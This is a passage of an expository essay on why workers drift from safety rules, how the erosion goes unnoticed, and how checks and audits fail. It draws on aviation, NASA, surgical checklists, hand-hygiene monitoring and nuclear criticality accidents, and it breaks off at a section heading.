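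Necessary violations are the hardest to blame on the worker. British Rail's rule book forbade shunters, who coupled wagons, from standing between wagons while an engine was pushing them. But sometimes the coupling was too short to reach unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only as the wagons met. The shunter then had to stand between moving wagons or leave the job undone. In British Rail's last years, several shunters a year died between the buffers.

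Reason argues that safety rules help to create situations in which workers have to break them. After an accident, managers tend to ban whatever action contributed to it. Over the years the range of permitted actions shrinks, while the range of actions needed to finish the job on time may stay the same. Eventually some of the necessary actions are against the rules. Once people have broken a rule because they had to, they often find that the forbidden way is easier and keep using it when they don't have to.

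In a study of 182 workers on a North Sea platform, four factors accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in rule-breaking: whether workers expected to break rules, whether they saw an opportunity, how skilled and powerful they felt, and how well the work had been planned. This result is less impressive than it looks, because asking people whether they expect to break rules is close to asking whether they break them, though Reason regards it as unusually accurate. The planning factor is more informative, because planning is normally a manager's job.

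### The helicopters over Iraq

Scott Snook, a US Army officer turned organisational researcher, studied what happens when several groups drift from the written rules separately. His book *Friendly Fire* (2000) is about the events of 14 April 1994, when two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board.

The fighters and helicopters were there to enforce or support a no-fly zone, and an American radar aircraft was supposed to track all the aircraft. The written plan contained several protections against this kind of accident. Aircraft were to stay out of the zone each day until fighters had searched it. Inside the zone, friendly aircraft were to switch to an assigned radio frequency and set their transponders, which answer radar queries automatically, to an assigned code.

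The helicopter crews had come to work differently from the written rule. They often entered the zone before the fighters, stayed on the frequency they had used on the way in, and used the same transponder code inside the zone as outside it. The radar aircraft's crew had come to give helicopters little attention. These habits suited each group's work, and the helicopters had flown in the area for about three years without such an accident.

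Snook called this process practical drift. Each group adjusts the general rules to its own tasks, and the differences are harmless while the groups work mostly independently. On the morning of the shootdown, the groups suddenly depended on one another, and each still expected the others to follow the plan. The fighter pilots knew they were supposed to be the first aircraft in the zone, so they had little reason to expect friendly helicopters. Their transponder query on the assigned code got no answer, and after a quick visual pass they mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters.

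Rasmussen describes pressure on a single organisation. Snook adds that a group can find a way of working that is safe for its own task but removes a protection that people elsewhere rely on. In a uranium plant, the person who wrote the safety analysis may still be relying on the sampling check long after the night shift has abandoned it.

### Challenger and the moving standard

In these examples, somebody departed from a written rule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a different process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members. The book introduced the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which a group comes to accept as normal what it once treated as a warning.

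Each joint between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals called O-rings. Under the design, hot gas was never supposed to damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They calculated how much rubber a ring could lose and still seal the joint, found the damage well within that margin, and accepted the risk. When more damage appeared on later flights, they had a precedent and a margin to compare it with. By 1985 gas had blown past the first ring in some joints, and engineers had come to expect damage and were counting on the second ring as a backup.

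The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch because the rubber O-rings in the booster joints might not seal in the unusually cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

Vaughan found that managers had largely followed NASA's rules, although she had expected to find them breaking safety rules to keep to the launch schedule. The O-ring damage went through the formal reviews, and the managers granted waivers by the official procedure. The presidential commission had criticised them for not telling the senior officials who approved the launch about the engineers' objections, but Vaughan argued that NASA's reporting rules did not require them to. However, the standard of acceptable risk that people applied while following the rules had shifted.

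This makes her finding more worrying than an account of rule-breaking would be. An inspector comparing NASA's conduct with its procedures would have found little wrong. To see the change, the inspector would have had to compare the engineers' judgement in 1985 with their judgement in 1981 and ask what evidence justified the difference. There was some evidence, because the engineers had done tests and calculations at each stage. This is partly why the people involved found the process so persuasive.

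Many later writers use "normalization of deviance" for any habitual rule-breaking. That extension is reasonable, but it omits Vaughan's most surprising observation.

### A rule that pilots almost never follow

Airlines can measure non-compliance because flight recorders register what crews do even when nothing goes wrong. As an aircraft nears the runway, it should be on the correct path, at the correct speed, descending at a moderate rate, with its wheels and flaps set for landing. Most airlines require the crew to go around (climb away and try again) if the aircraft isn't "stable" in this sense by a given height. One widely used guideline sets that height at 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather.

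Flight crews rarely follow the rule that they must abandon the landing and go around when an approach is unstable. In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) estimated that 3.5 to 4 per cent of approaches are unstable and that crews go around in only about 3 per cent of those. Out of 1,000 approaches, then, 35 to 40 are unstable, and the crew goes around in about one of them.

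The 3 per cent figure is old and comes partly from a review of the year 2011, although airlines that tracked their own rates told the project privately that theirs were between 3 and 5 per cent. The web page for the Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* gives the same figure, and later research has continued to quote it. Unstable approaches may also be undercounted, because most policies require a go-around if the aircraft is outside even one limit, but airlines told Blajev and Curtis that their monitoring programmes only reported approaches outside more than one.

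The project surveyed 2,340 pilots around the world to find out why crews land. About half had experienced both a go-around and an unstable landing in the previous five years, and the researchers randomly assigned each of these pilots to describe one or the other. The random assignment helps separate the effects of the situation from differences in how cautious pilots are. Some of their average answers appear below.

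| Question | Pilots recalling a go-around | Pilots recalling an unstable landing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with company policy (1–6) | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| Judged the instability risky or unmanageable (1–6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Influence of the instability on the decision (1–4) | 2.98 | 1.57 |
| Influence of pressure from colleagues or the profession to land (1–4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Influence of commercial pressure to land (1–4) | 1.43 | 1.60 |
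| Influence of company pressure to land (1–4) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Thought afterwards that they should have decided differently (1–6) | 1.43 | 4.15 |

The pilots seem to have landed mainly because they thought they could handle the approach. Those who landed agreed with the policy about as much as those who went around, but they saw much less danger in their particular approach. They reported little direct pressure from the company, which only partly fits Rasmussen's model. Pressure may still have affected them without their noticing, or it may have done so long ago, when they were learning what experienced captains did.

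Surveyed pilots who had landed from an unstable approach mostly called the landing normal, with average scores of only about 1.5 out of 6 for a hard landing or reduced control on the runway. They reported little criticism from their companies, and only 45 per cent said that their company reprimanded pilots for landing from an unstable approach. Yet many regretted the decision. Blajev and Curtis suggest that pilots don't anticipate this regret when they decide to land, and that some later justify the landing to themselves by deciding that the policy is unrealistic.

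The survey's results should be treated with caution because pilots volunteered for it and were recalling events from about three years earlier on average. Random assignment also couldn't make the events alike. Pilots who went around were more likely to report wind shear (20 per cent against 13), poor visibility of the runway (19 against 10) and a wet, icy or otherwise contaminated runway (12 against 6), so they may have judged their approaches more dangerous because the approaches really were more dangerous.

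Managers knew little about compliance rates. The project questioned 128 airline managers, and the 34 who estimated the industry's compliance rate gave an average of 20 per cent. The 54 who estimated their own airline's rate gave an average of 34 per cent. Only 164 of the 880 people who visited the managers' survey completed it, but Blajev and Curtis suspect that the managers who answered were more interested in the subject than most.

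Blajev and Curtis describe the landings as a case of normalization of deviance. Their figures support the idea that the industry has accepted non-compliance as normal, but they don't show that practice drifted, because the compliance rate has stayed about the same for years. Pilots may have gradually stopped following the rule, or they may never have followed it. A couple of airlines reported compliance of nearly 100 per cent, so the low rate elsewhere isn't inevitable.

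### When the written rule is wrong

The pilots may also have reason to question the usual 1,000-foot limit. Blajev and Curtis found that pilots would set lower limits, at roughly 800 feet for being on the correct path and 500 feet for speed and rate of descent. The Foundation's own guideline allowed pilots circling to land to level their wings as late as 300 feet, so a pilot could reasonably ask why being slightly off course at 900 feet was unacceptable.

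Go-arounds have risks too. Crews reported that about one in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. If crews went around from all 40 unstable approaches in every 1,000 approaches, there would be about four such outcomes per 1,000, compared with roughly one per 8,000 now. Blajev and Curtis still think that better compliance would prevent many accidents. They multiply the 65 per cent of accidents that happen during approach and landing by the 83 per cent of runway overruns and similar accidents that a go-around could have averted in one 16-year study, and conclude that going around could prevent 54 per cent of all accidents. This estimate is probably too high, because it applies a figure for runway accidents to every approach and landing accident and doesn't subtract any accidents that the extra go-arounds would cause. Just over half of the landing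 accidents in that study followed a stable approach, which the rule as usually written would have allowed to continue. The project concluded that existing guidance might encourage go-arounds from approaches with very little risk, and it proposed revised limits for airlines to test.

Busby and Iszatt-White, in *Rationalizing Violation*, describe researchers as "sharply divided" over whether breaking safety rules is dangerous disorder or a reasonable way of getting by. Hale and Borys, in *Working to rule, or working safely?* (2013), reviewed research since 1986 and found two opposing views of what a rule is. On one view, experts work out the safe way to do a job, managers impose it, and violations are bad behaviour to suppress. On the other, rules are local and changeable, the people doing the work are the experts, and much of their skill lies in adapting rules to situations the rule-writers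 didn't foresee.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker is the best-known advocate of the second view. He argues that work as people do it will always differ from work as managers imagine it, because workers have to meet several goals at once and conditions keep changing. In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (2003), he describes two ways that procedures can fail in use. People can stick to a procedure that doesn't fit the situation, or depart from one without knowing enough to do so safely. An investigator who treats every departure as the problem will overlook the accidents that people cause by following procedures and the ones they prevent by departing from them.

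Reason attributed nearly 70 per cent of human performance problems in the nuclear industry to procedures that were wrong, out of date, unworkable, missing or impossible to understand. *Bending the rules* cites American nuclear studies in which most problems with procedures involved people following incorrect ones. Rasmussen, whose model inspired much of the writing on drift, thought that people practically never follow instructions to the letter. He noted that civil servants can strike simply by working according to the rules.

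More detailed rules don't necessarily help. In *Safety regulation*, Hale, Borys and Adams distinguish rules that set a goal ("drive safely") from rules that prescribe an action ("wear an approved hard hat on the site"). Action rules are easier to enforce because an inspector can see whether people comply. But the more closely a rule prescribes an action, the more exceptions it has, and following it in some of those cases may be dangerous. Regulators often respond to an accident by adding more action rules, which bring more exceptions.

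Dekker has also helped to study useful departures directly. In *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 members of a Dutch air force squadron and collected 33 situations in which goals such as safety, productivity and compliance conflicted. The squadron had developed its own routines for many of them. For instance, getting permission to use land for an exercise took at least two weeks of paperwork, so members submitted the necessary information on a single page instead. This saved a lot of time and was within the rules, but other routines broke them.

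The researchers call these routines "local ingenuity" to avoid assuming that a departure from the rule is a fault. But squadron members introduced the routines and passed them on informally, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone had tested them for new risks. The helicopter crews over Iraq could also have described their choice of radio frequency as local ingenuity. The study is small, and the researchers picked the squadron because it seemed good at inventing such routines, so the findings can't indicate how often these routines make work safer.

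Hale and Borys accept each view only in part. They want organisations to make monitoring and revising rules central to managing them, so that good adaptations become official and bad ones are detected.

### Telling drift from useful adaptation

Departures from a procedure can be dangerous or helpful, so finding that people no longer follow it is only the start of an assessment. The cases suggest several things to look for before an accident happens.

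The most important question about a new practice is whether it still does what the rule was for. Suppose a rule requires uranium workers to wait for a laboratory to measure the concentration of each batch before they add it to a tank. If they stop waiting because they have an accurate instrument that measures the concentration in two minutes, they break the rule but still check each batch before it enters the tank. If they add the batches first and send the samples at the end of the shift, they still complete the paperwork, but nobody checks the concentration until the uranium is already in the tank.

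The danger of a change in practice also depends on who knows about it. The helicopter crews' habits were dangerous mainly because the fighter pilots didn't know about them. If everyone who relied on the transponder code had agreed on a different one, departing from the written plan would have done much less harm.

An adaptation is easier to trust if people judge it against the original hazard every time, rather than against the previous adaptation, and can name the point at which they would stop. At NASA, earlier damage to the O-rings became part of the argument for accepting more damage. A run of successes is weak evidence that a practice is safe. If a practice causes an accident 1 time in 10,000, a crew has about a 90 per cent chance of doing it 1,000 times without an accident.

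Finally, people adapt better when they can see the results. A park visitor who cuts across the grass quickly finds out whether the ground is too muddy, but a worker filling a tank with uranium gets no comparable signal, so there is little reason to expect experience to lead him to a safe practice.

Critics also object, more basically, that people identify drift only in hindsight. Workers are always adjusting procedures, so an investigator who looks for departures after an accident will find some. The investigator can then present them as steps toward the accident, even if a hundred similar plants made the same adjustments without having one. Rasmussen himself warned that it would always be easy to find someone who had broken a formal rule by following established practice, and that this person was likely to be punished for it.

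In a 1999 analysis of 76 approach and landing accidents and serious incidents, a Flight Safety Foundation task force found that crews had started a go-around in only 17 per cent, fewer than its analysts had expected. Without a comparison group, this figure is very weak evidence about what caused the accidents. If crews in ordinary service go around from only 3 per cent of unstable approaches, the crews in the accidents might have been more willing to go around than most. The two figures aren't properly comparable, though, because the accident flights probably faced worse conditions and not all of their approaches were unstable.

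Vaughan tried to avoid hindsight by reconstructing from NASA's records what people knew and believed at each stage. This made the decisions easier to understand, but she was still studying a launch she knew had failed. A stronger test would be to record how practice was changing at many sites, predict which changes were dangerous, and compare the predictions with later accidents. Accidents are rare, so this could take a very long time.

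The objection is weaker where someone can work out the danger without waiting for an accident. A criticality specialist can calculate the neutron multiplication factor for the way workers actually fill a tank, as well as for the written procedure. If the factor for the actual practice is too close to 1, the practice is dangerous, even after many years without an accident. But the specialist can do this calculation only if he knows what the workers are doing.

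## Why the erosion goes unnoticed

Plants have few reliable ways to find out that a practice has changed. Accidents are too rare to reveal that workers have stopped doing a check, and every uneventful shortcut makes the next one feel safer. The paperwork often stays complete, and people tend to follow the rule while an inspector is watching.

### The remaining controls hide the loss

In the uranium example, the accident frequency rises from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year once the sampling check misses half the problems. The average wait for an accident is one divided by the frequency:

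1 ÷ (5 × 10⁻⁵ per year) = 20,000 years.

When the check worked properly, the expected time between accidents was a million years, but nobody who works at the plant for 30 years could tell from its accident record whether the check had degraded.

Accidents can happen in many ways at a real plant. Suppose this one has 100 tanks like the first, and the same habit has spread to all of them. The plant would then have an accident every 200 years on average, compared with every 10,000 years if all the checks were sound. The NRC's goal was no more than one criticality in 100 years across the whole industry, and this plant alone would account for half of that.

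Even with decayed checks, the plant would have an 86 per cent chance of getting through 30 years without an accident, compared with 99.7 per cent with sound checks. An outsider who initially thought sound and decayed checks equally likely should therefore still put the chance of decay at 46 per cent after 30 accident-free years.

The decay matters most if an interlock is later out of action. If a technician disables the interlock on one tank and forgets to restore it, an accident would be expected about once in 1,000 years with a sound sampling check, but once in 20 years with the decayed one. The technician may well assume that the sampling will still prevent an accident.

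The plant could detect the decay much sooner by counting how often the interlocks close a valve. If workers sample each batch before transferring it, an interlock should close a valve only when the sampling has missed a dangerous batch. The 100 tanks together receive about ten dangerous batches a year. A sound check misses 1 in 100 of these, so one of the interlocks trips about once in ten years. The decayed check misses half, so there are about five trips a year. This rise would be obvious within a year or two, whereas the decay might take centuries to cause an accident.

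When an interlock trips on five batches, somebody has to ask why those batches got that far. A supervisor could just as easily conclude from five successful trips that the plant is well protected.

### Near misses that look like successes

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley define a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert failure. They argue that organisations learn little from near misses because managers count them as successes.

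In one study, participants rated the manager of a space project whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure, depending on which version they read. They gave similar ratings to the manager who succeeded and the one who was lucky to avoid failure, and rated both much higher than the manager whose mission failed. The participants included NASA employees and contractors as well as students, so experience of real missions didn't prevent the effect.

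In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses change what people do next. They showed every participant the same data on earlier failures, but only one group read an extra paragraph about near misses. That group was more willing to choose the risky option, even though a near miss is evidence that the hazard is real and should, if anything, make a careful reader more worried.

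In these vignette studies, people read about a situation and decided what they would do. They risked nothing by choosing badly, so the size of the effect may be different in a plant. However, Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from 1978 on real decisions, which suggest that people who happened to escape flood damage became more likely to let their flood insurance lapse. Some may have had other reasons for dropping it, such as the cost.

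Near misses can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret them. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios such as an approaching hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger afterwards and took more risks. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to protect themselves. The way a plant's log describes an event may therefore affect what people learn from it. For example, the same trip could accurately be logged as "interlock operated correctly" or "dangerous batch reached the last control".

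A worker who skips the sampling usually finishes the job without an accident or even a near miss, so nothing interrupts the normalization of deviance.

### What 1,000 uneventful shortcuts prove

Experience without an accident is evidence of something, and statisticians have a simple way to work out how much. Let *p* be the chance of an accident each time someone takes a shortcut. If that chance is the same every time and the occasions are independent, the chance of *n* shortcuts without an accident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

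(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended to surgeons for any *n* above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). A surgeon's record of 100 operations without a death is still compatible with a death rate of up to 3 per cent, so it doesn't justify telling the next patient that nobody dies of the procedure.

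For 1,000 uneventful shortcuts the bound is 3 in 1,000, or about 1 in 333. The workers have good evidence that the shortcut causes an accident less than 1 time in 100, but none that it is anywhere near as safe as the plant needs. At 100 transfers a year, a chance of 1 in 333 would mean an accident about every three years. The plant would have to run for 300,000 years without an accident to show by experience alone that the frequency was below the NRC's limit of 10⁻⁵ a year.

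Workers who have skipped the check 1,000 times without an accident have less evidence that skipping it is safe than they seem to, because only one batch in 1,000 is dangerous. They have probably needed the check about once, and the interlock may have saved them that time. One safe outcome is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent.

The rule of three also has critics. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should use everything they know about a hazard, rather than choose a cautious bound from the clean record alone. A specialist at the uranium plant, for example, may have test results for the interlock and a calculation of how much uranium the tank can safely hold. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that combining several of these bounds compounds their pessimism. If each of two independent controls has a 5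 per cent chance of being worse than its bound, there is only a 1 in 400 chance that both are, so the product of the two bounds is much too pessimistic.

Both criticisms are fair, and a good analyst could reasonably conclude that the tank's risk is much lower than 1 in 333. But that confidence would come almost entirely from testing the interlock and studying the tank, not from the 1,000 shortcuts.

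### A complete set of records

Managers could look at work records instead of waiting for accidents. At the uranium plant, however, an auditor who compares the number of laboratory results with the number of batches will find perfect compliance even if workers send all their samples at the end of the shift. The auditor would have to compare the times of each result and transfer to see that the check had stopped working.

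A large real example is the 19-item surgical checklist developed by the World Health Organization (WHO). Surgical teams go through it aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm, for example, the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient has had antibiotics.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

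The researchers worked hard to get teams to use the checklist. Each hospital had a local project leader and a full-time data collector, and the main investigators visited every site. The share of patients who received all six safety steps that the researchers measured rose from 34.2 per cent before the checklist to 56.7 per cent afterwards. More than two-fifths of patients still missed at least one step while the researchers were paying close attention.

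The trial had no separate control group, so something else may have improved at the same time. The fall in deaths was clearest in the poorer countries. In the four hospitals in rich countries, the death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could have been chance.

From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards, covering more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals.

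| | Eight-hospital trial | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures or patients, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Measure of compliance | All six safety steps done for 56.7% of patients | Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010 |

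The fall in deaths in Ontario was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.91, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), and complications hardly changed. Yet in the first half of 2013, nearly all of the 97 large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99 or 100 per cent of operations.

The two compliance figures measure different things. Researchers in the eight-hospital trial recorded whether patients received particular steps. In Ontario, a coordinator, often a nurse in the operating room, recorded whether the team had completed the checklist. That record can look the same whether the team checked carefully or hurriedly, as can the second signature on a hospital drug chart.

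### The argument over Ontario

Many supporters of the checklist blamed the way Ontario had introduced it. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, wrote in an editorial published with the study that the checklist had probably failed because "it was not actually used". The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes his explanation that some surgeons in every hospital resist the checklist, and that whoever is responsible for the form will make sure every box is ticked. In an interview, PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), he added that the list is mainly a way to get everyone in the room to feel responsible for the patient, but a form can't record that very well.

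Atul Gawande, a surgeon whose team had helped to develop the list, made a similar argument in *When checklists work and when they don’t*. British hospitals had also reported almost universal adoption, he wrote, but observers there saw teams follow the critical elements in just 9 per cent of cases. He compared the Ontario study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug. He also thought three months was too soon to look for results and the study was too small to tell whether a 9 per cent fall in deaths was real.

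Bryce Taylor and three colleagues agreed in their Longwoods reply, *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!*, and added that nobody audited Ontario's compliance reports. Two of them had led Toronto's part of the original trial. One of the study's analyses gave a P value of 0.07 for the fall in deaths, and they wrongly took this to mean they could be 93 per cent confident that failing to use the checklist had caused about 70 deaths. A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the checklist had no effect.

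In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues replied that few of their critics had considered whether the checklist might be less effective than everyone hoped. The original trial suggested that it prevented about half of surgical deaths, but earlier research had estimated that even perfect care would prevent far fewer. Many checklist items, such as marking the surgical site, were already standard practice in North America. Urbach and colleagues also said they had used the same methods as the studies their critics preferred.

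Both sides have a point about the size of the Ontario study, which was easily large enough to detect the halving of deaths in the original trial but could have missed a smaller benefit that would still save many lives. The width of its confidence interval implies that it had roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true fall in deaths of about a sixth. One American programme that combined the checklist with team training reported an 18 per cent reduction in deaths, near the limit of what the Ontario study could reliably detect.

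Comparing patients whose teams did and didn't complete the list won't settle the matter either. In a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues discuss, teams fully completed the list for only 39 per cent of operations after it became compulsory. The odds of death for those patients were 77 per cent lower than before the hospital introduced the list, while the odds for patients whose teams skipped it were 57 per cent higher. Teams are more likely to skip a checklist in an emergency, when the patient is already in greater danger, so the comparison probably makes the list look much more effective than it is.

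Ontario had a compliance figure for every hospital, but experts still couldn't agree on whether surgical teams had used the checklist properly. The province couldn't tell from a reported rate of 98 per cent whether it needed to improve how teams used the checklist or needed a better checklist.

### Clean hands when the auditor is watching

Leape concluded in an editorial that only direct observation of the work reveals the true compliance rate. But people often behave differently when they know they are being watched (the Hawthorne effect). The Office of Technology Assessment worried about this effect with respirators, and hospitals have since measured it with hand-washing.

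*Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014) used an electronic system that recorded every use of soap and alcohol rub in two hospital units for eight months. The system also tracked the location of the hospital's hand hygiene auditors, so the researchers could compare use of the dispensers an auditor could see with use of those out of sight.

| Situation | Uses per dispenser per hour |
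|---|---|
| Auditor could see the dispenser | 3.75 |
| Other dispensers at the same time, out of the auditor's sight | 1.48 |
| One to five minutes before the auditor arrived | 1.50 |
| Same dispensers a week earlier | 1.07 |

The handwashing rate was only 1.50 in the minutes before the auditor arrived, and it rose afterwards. This suggests that the increase did not come from auditors choosing to visit at busy times, when staff would have washed their hands more anyway. The rate rose in the hallways but did not change significantly inside patient rooms.

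The system counted how often people used the dispensers, not how often they should have, so its figures aren't compliance rates. A study in a Brazilian intensive care unit came closer to measuring compliance, because its sensors also detected when someone should clean their hands. According to *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, human observers recorded compliance of 56.3 per cent in one phase and 64.7 per cent in another. The electronic system roughly agreed, recording 51.0 and 70.6 per cent. With no observer present, an enhanced version of the system recorded 40.3 per cent, from more than 26,000 opportunities. The change of equipment may explain some of the drop, but the drop is much larger than the differences between the two methods.

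The size of the effect varies widely. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* reviews earlier comparisons of open and secret observation, in which the difference ranged from 7 to 34 percentage points. Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, found that the effect was brief on inpatient wards and depended on where the auditor was.

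It is difficult to observe staff secretly. In interviews for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, hospital staff said that people quickly recognise an auditor. At one site, when the auditors arrived, a nurse would go and warn the doctors and nurses on their rounds to wash their hands. Some hospitals used students as observers, but the staff soon worked out who they were.

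An inflated figure is a bigger problem when the inflation grows over time, because it can hide a decline from managers. If hand-washing with nobody watching dropped from 60 to 40 per cent over five years, but staff still managed 65 per cent whenever an auditor was present, the hospital's reports would show no change. If the inflation were constant, managers would still see the figure fall.

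## Four criticality accidents, step by step

After a serious accident, investigators find out what workers were really doing and which controls still worked. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000, Los Alamos report LA-13638) is the main collection of such findings for criticality accidents. It describes 22 accidents at plants that processed uranium or plutonium. Thirteen happened in Russia, seven in the United States, and one each in Britain and Japan. Nine people died, and three survivors lost limbs.

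The four most recent accidents are especially useful for comparing rules with hardware because they happened at plants that had good hardware but still relied on rules in places. By 1968, Russian plants had replaced more than 95 per cent of their wide process vessels with safer shapes, and American plants were also using narrow vessels.

### Idaho, October 1978

The Idaho Chemical Processing Plant recovered uranium from used reactor fuel. In one column, a solvent carrying uranium rose while water flowed down through it and washed out radioactive waste. The water contained aluminium nitrate, which kept the uranium in the solvent. At the correct strength, 0.75 molar (moles per litre), very little uranium moved into the water. Below about 0.5 molar, the water began to strip uranium out of the solvent. This water went back to the previous column, where fresh solvent picked up the uranium and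 returned it, so uranium accumulated as it circulated between the two columns.

Most of the column was only eight inches wide, which made it safe by its shape. It widened to two feet at the bottom, where the liquids separated. This wider section was safe only while the water in it contained little uranium.

The plant's criticality safety manager at the time of the accident later co-wrote *Reflections on the 1978 ICPP Criticality Accident* (Wilson and Jensen). It says the safety analysis relied on four controls to keep the aluminium nitrate concentrated enough: two density alarms, a rule for mixing the solution and a rule for sampling it. The table adds a valve and a chart recorder that also mattered.

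| Safeguard | Kind | Condition before the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Shut valve on the water line to the mixing tank | Engineered | Leaked for about a month |
| Rule for mixing the solution | Administrative | The solution was within limits on 15 September, but this rule offered no protection against water that leaked in later |
| Density alarm on the mixing tank | Active engineered | Out of order |
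| Density alarm on the feed tank | Active engineered | Approved in 1976 and shown on the plant's drawings, but never installed |
| Sampling before transfer to the feed tank | Administrative | Workers had an old copy of the procedure without this step |
| Chart recorder on the mixing tank | Instrument that someone had to read | Out of paper for weeks |

The leak diluted the solution from about 0.7 molar in mid-September to 0.31 by 1 October and 0.08 by 17 October. Some of this dilution happened while the process was shut down for repairs. The liquid level rose by only about 1 per cent a day, so a worker would have had to unroll several days of chart paper to notice the rise. Wilson and Jensen say the chart paper ran out on 19 September, while McLaughlin and colleagues say it ran out ten days later.

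There were other clues. Workers took considerably more solution out of the tank than anyone had mixed, and nobody asked where the extra had come from. A sample from late September was only 0.47 molar, but the result wasn't available until after the accident.

On the evening of 17 October, a worker who was having trouble controlling the column lowered its pressure. This let more concentrated solution flow into the wide section, which was probably already slightly critical. Radiation alarms sounded at about 8.40 p.m. By then the column held about 10 kilograms of uranium, compared with less than one in normal operation. Thick shielding protected the staff, and nobody received a significant dose, but the plant stayed shut for two years.

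On the NRC's later, simple scoring scale, two independent, regularly tested alarms and a worker's check would together make an accident 100,000 times rarer. At Idaho, both alarms and the sampling check were missing at once. Their failures had much in common because somebody had to repair one alarm, install the other and remove old copies of the procedure. Idaho National Laboratory confirms that the broken alarm was awaiting repair.

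The official investigation, summarised in *ICPP Criticality Event of October 17, 1978* (1980), found that almost all the supervisors and managers interviewed knew that workers did not routinely follow procedures. The investigators blamed the accident on management's failure to keep the administrative controls and alarms from deteriorating. The safety analysts were working from drawings that showed an alarm the plant didn't have.

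### The Siberian Chemical Combine, December 1978

Two months later, at the Siberian Chemical Combine in Seversk, a container that was supposed to hold one plutonium ingot ended up with four.

The containers were a passive engineered control. Each had a cadmium lining and a thick layer of polyethylene, which cut the flow of neutrons between neighbouring containers enough that workers could safely store any number side by side. But each container had room for several ingots, and only a rule limited how many went in. The general limit in the building was two ingots with a combined weight of no more than 4 kilograms. In the glovebox where the accident happened, the limit was one ingot of any weight. The plant assumed that skilled, disciplined workers would never load more than twice the limit.

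McLaughlin and colleagues call the two workers A and B. Worker A had written instructions for moving finished ingots out of the glovebox and new ones in. He made the first moves correctly. He was under pressure to finish quickly, so he asked Worker B to help, although the rules forbade workers to do each other's tasks.

Worker A asked B to replace two finished ingots with two new ones. B, who had no written instructions, instead moved a different ingot into a container that already held one, which broke the one-ingot limit. He then brought in one new ingot and left the two finished ones where they were.

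When Worker A came back from another job, he didn't check what Worker B had done. He picked up the two finished ingots, thinking they were the new ones, and began putting both into the container that already held two. Two ingots would have exceeded the limit even in an empty container. As the fourth went in, he saw a flash and felt heat on his hands and arms. The reaction stopped at once because the metal expanded and the last ingot came out, either because he pulled it out or because the expansion ejected it.

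The four ingots weighed 10.68 kilograms, more than two and a half times the building's general limit. Worker A received about 250 rad to his whole body and more than 2,000 rad to his arms and hands. Surgeons had to amputate his arms up to the elbows. Seven other people received between 5 and 60 rad.

No equipment failed. The limit depended on two people, but their mistakes were not independent, because B's mistake left A with a false idea of which ingots were which. A container with room for only one ingot would have prevented B's first mistake, however badly the two communicated.

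This accident may not have resulted from procedural drift. McLaughlin and colleagues don't report whether workers at the plant often helped each other or overfilled containers, so the accident could have followed years of small departures from the rules or departures on a single shift.

### Novosibirsk, May 1997

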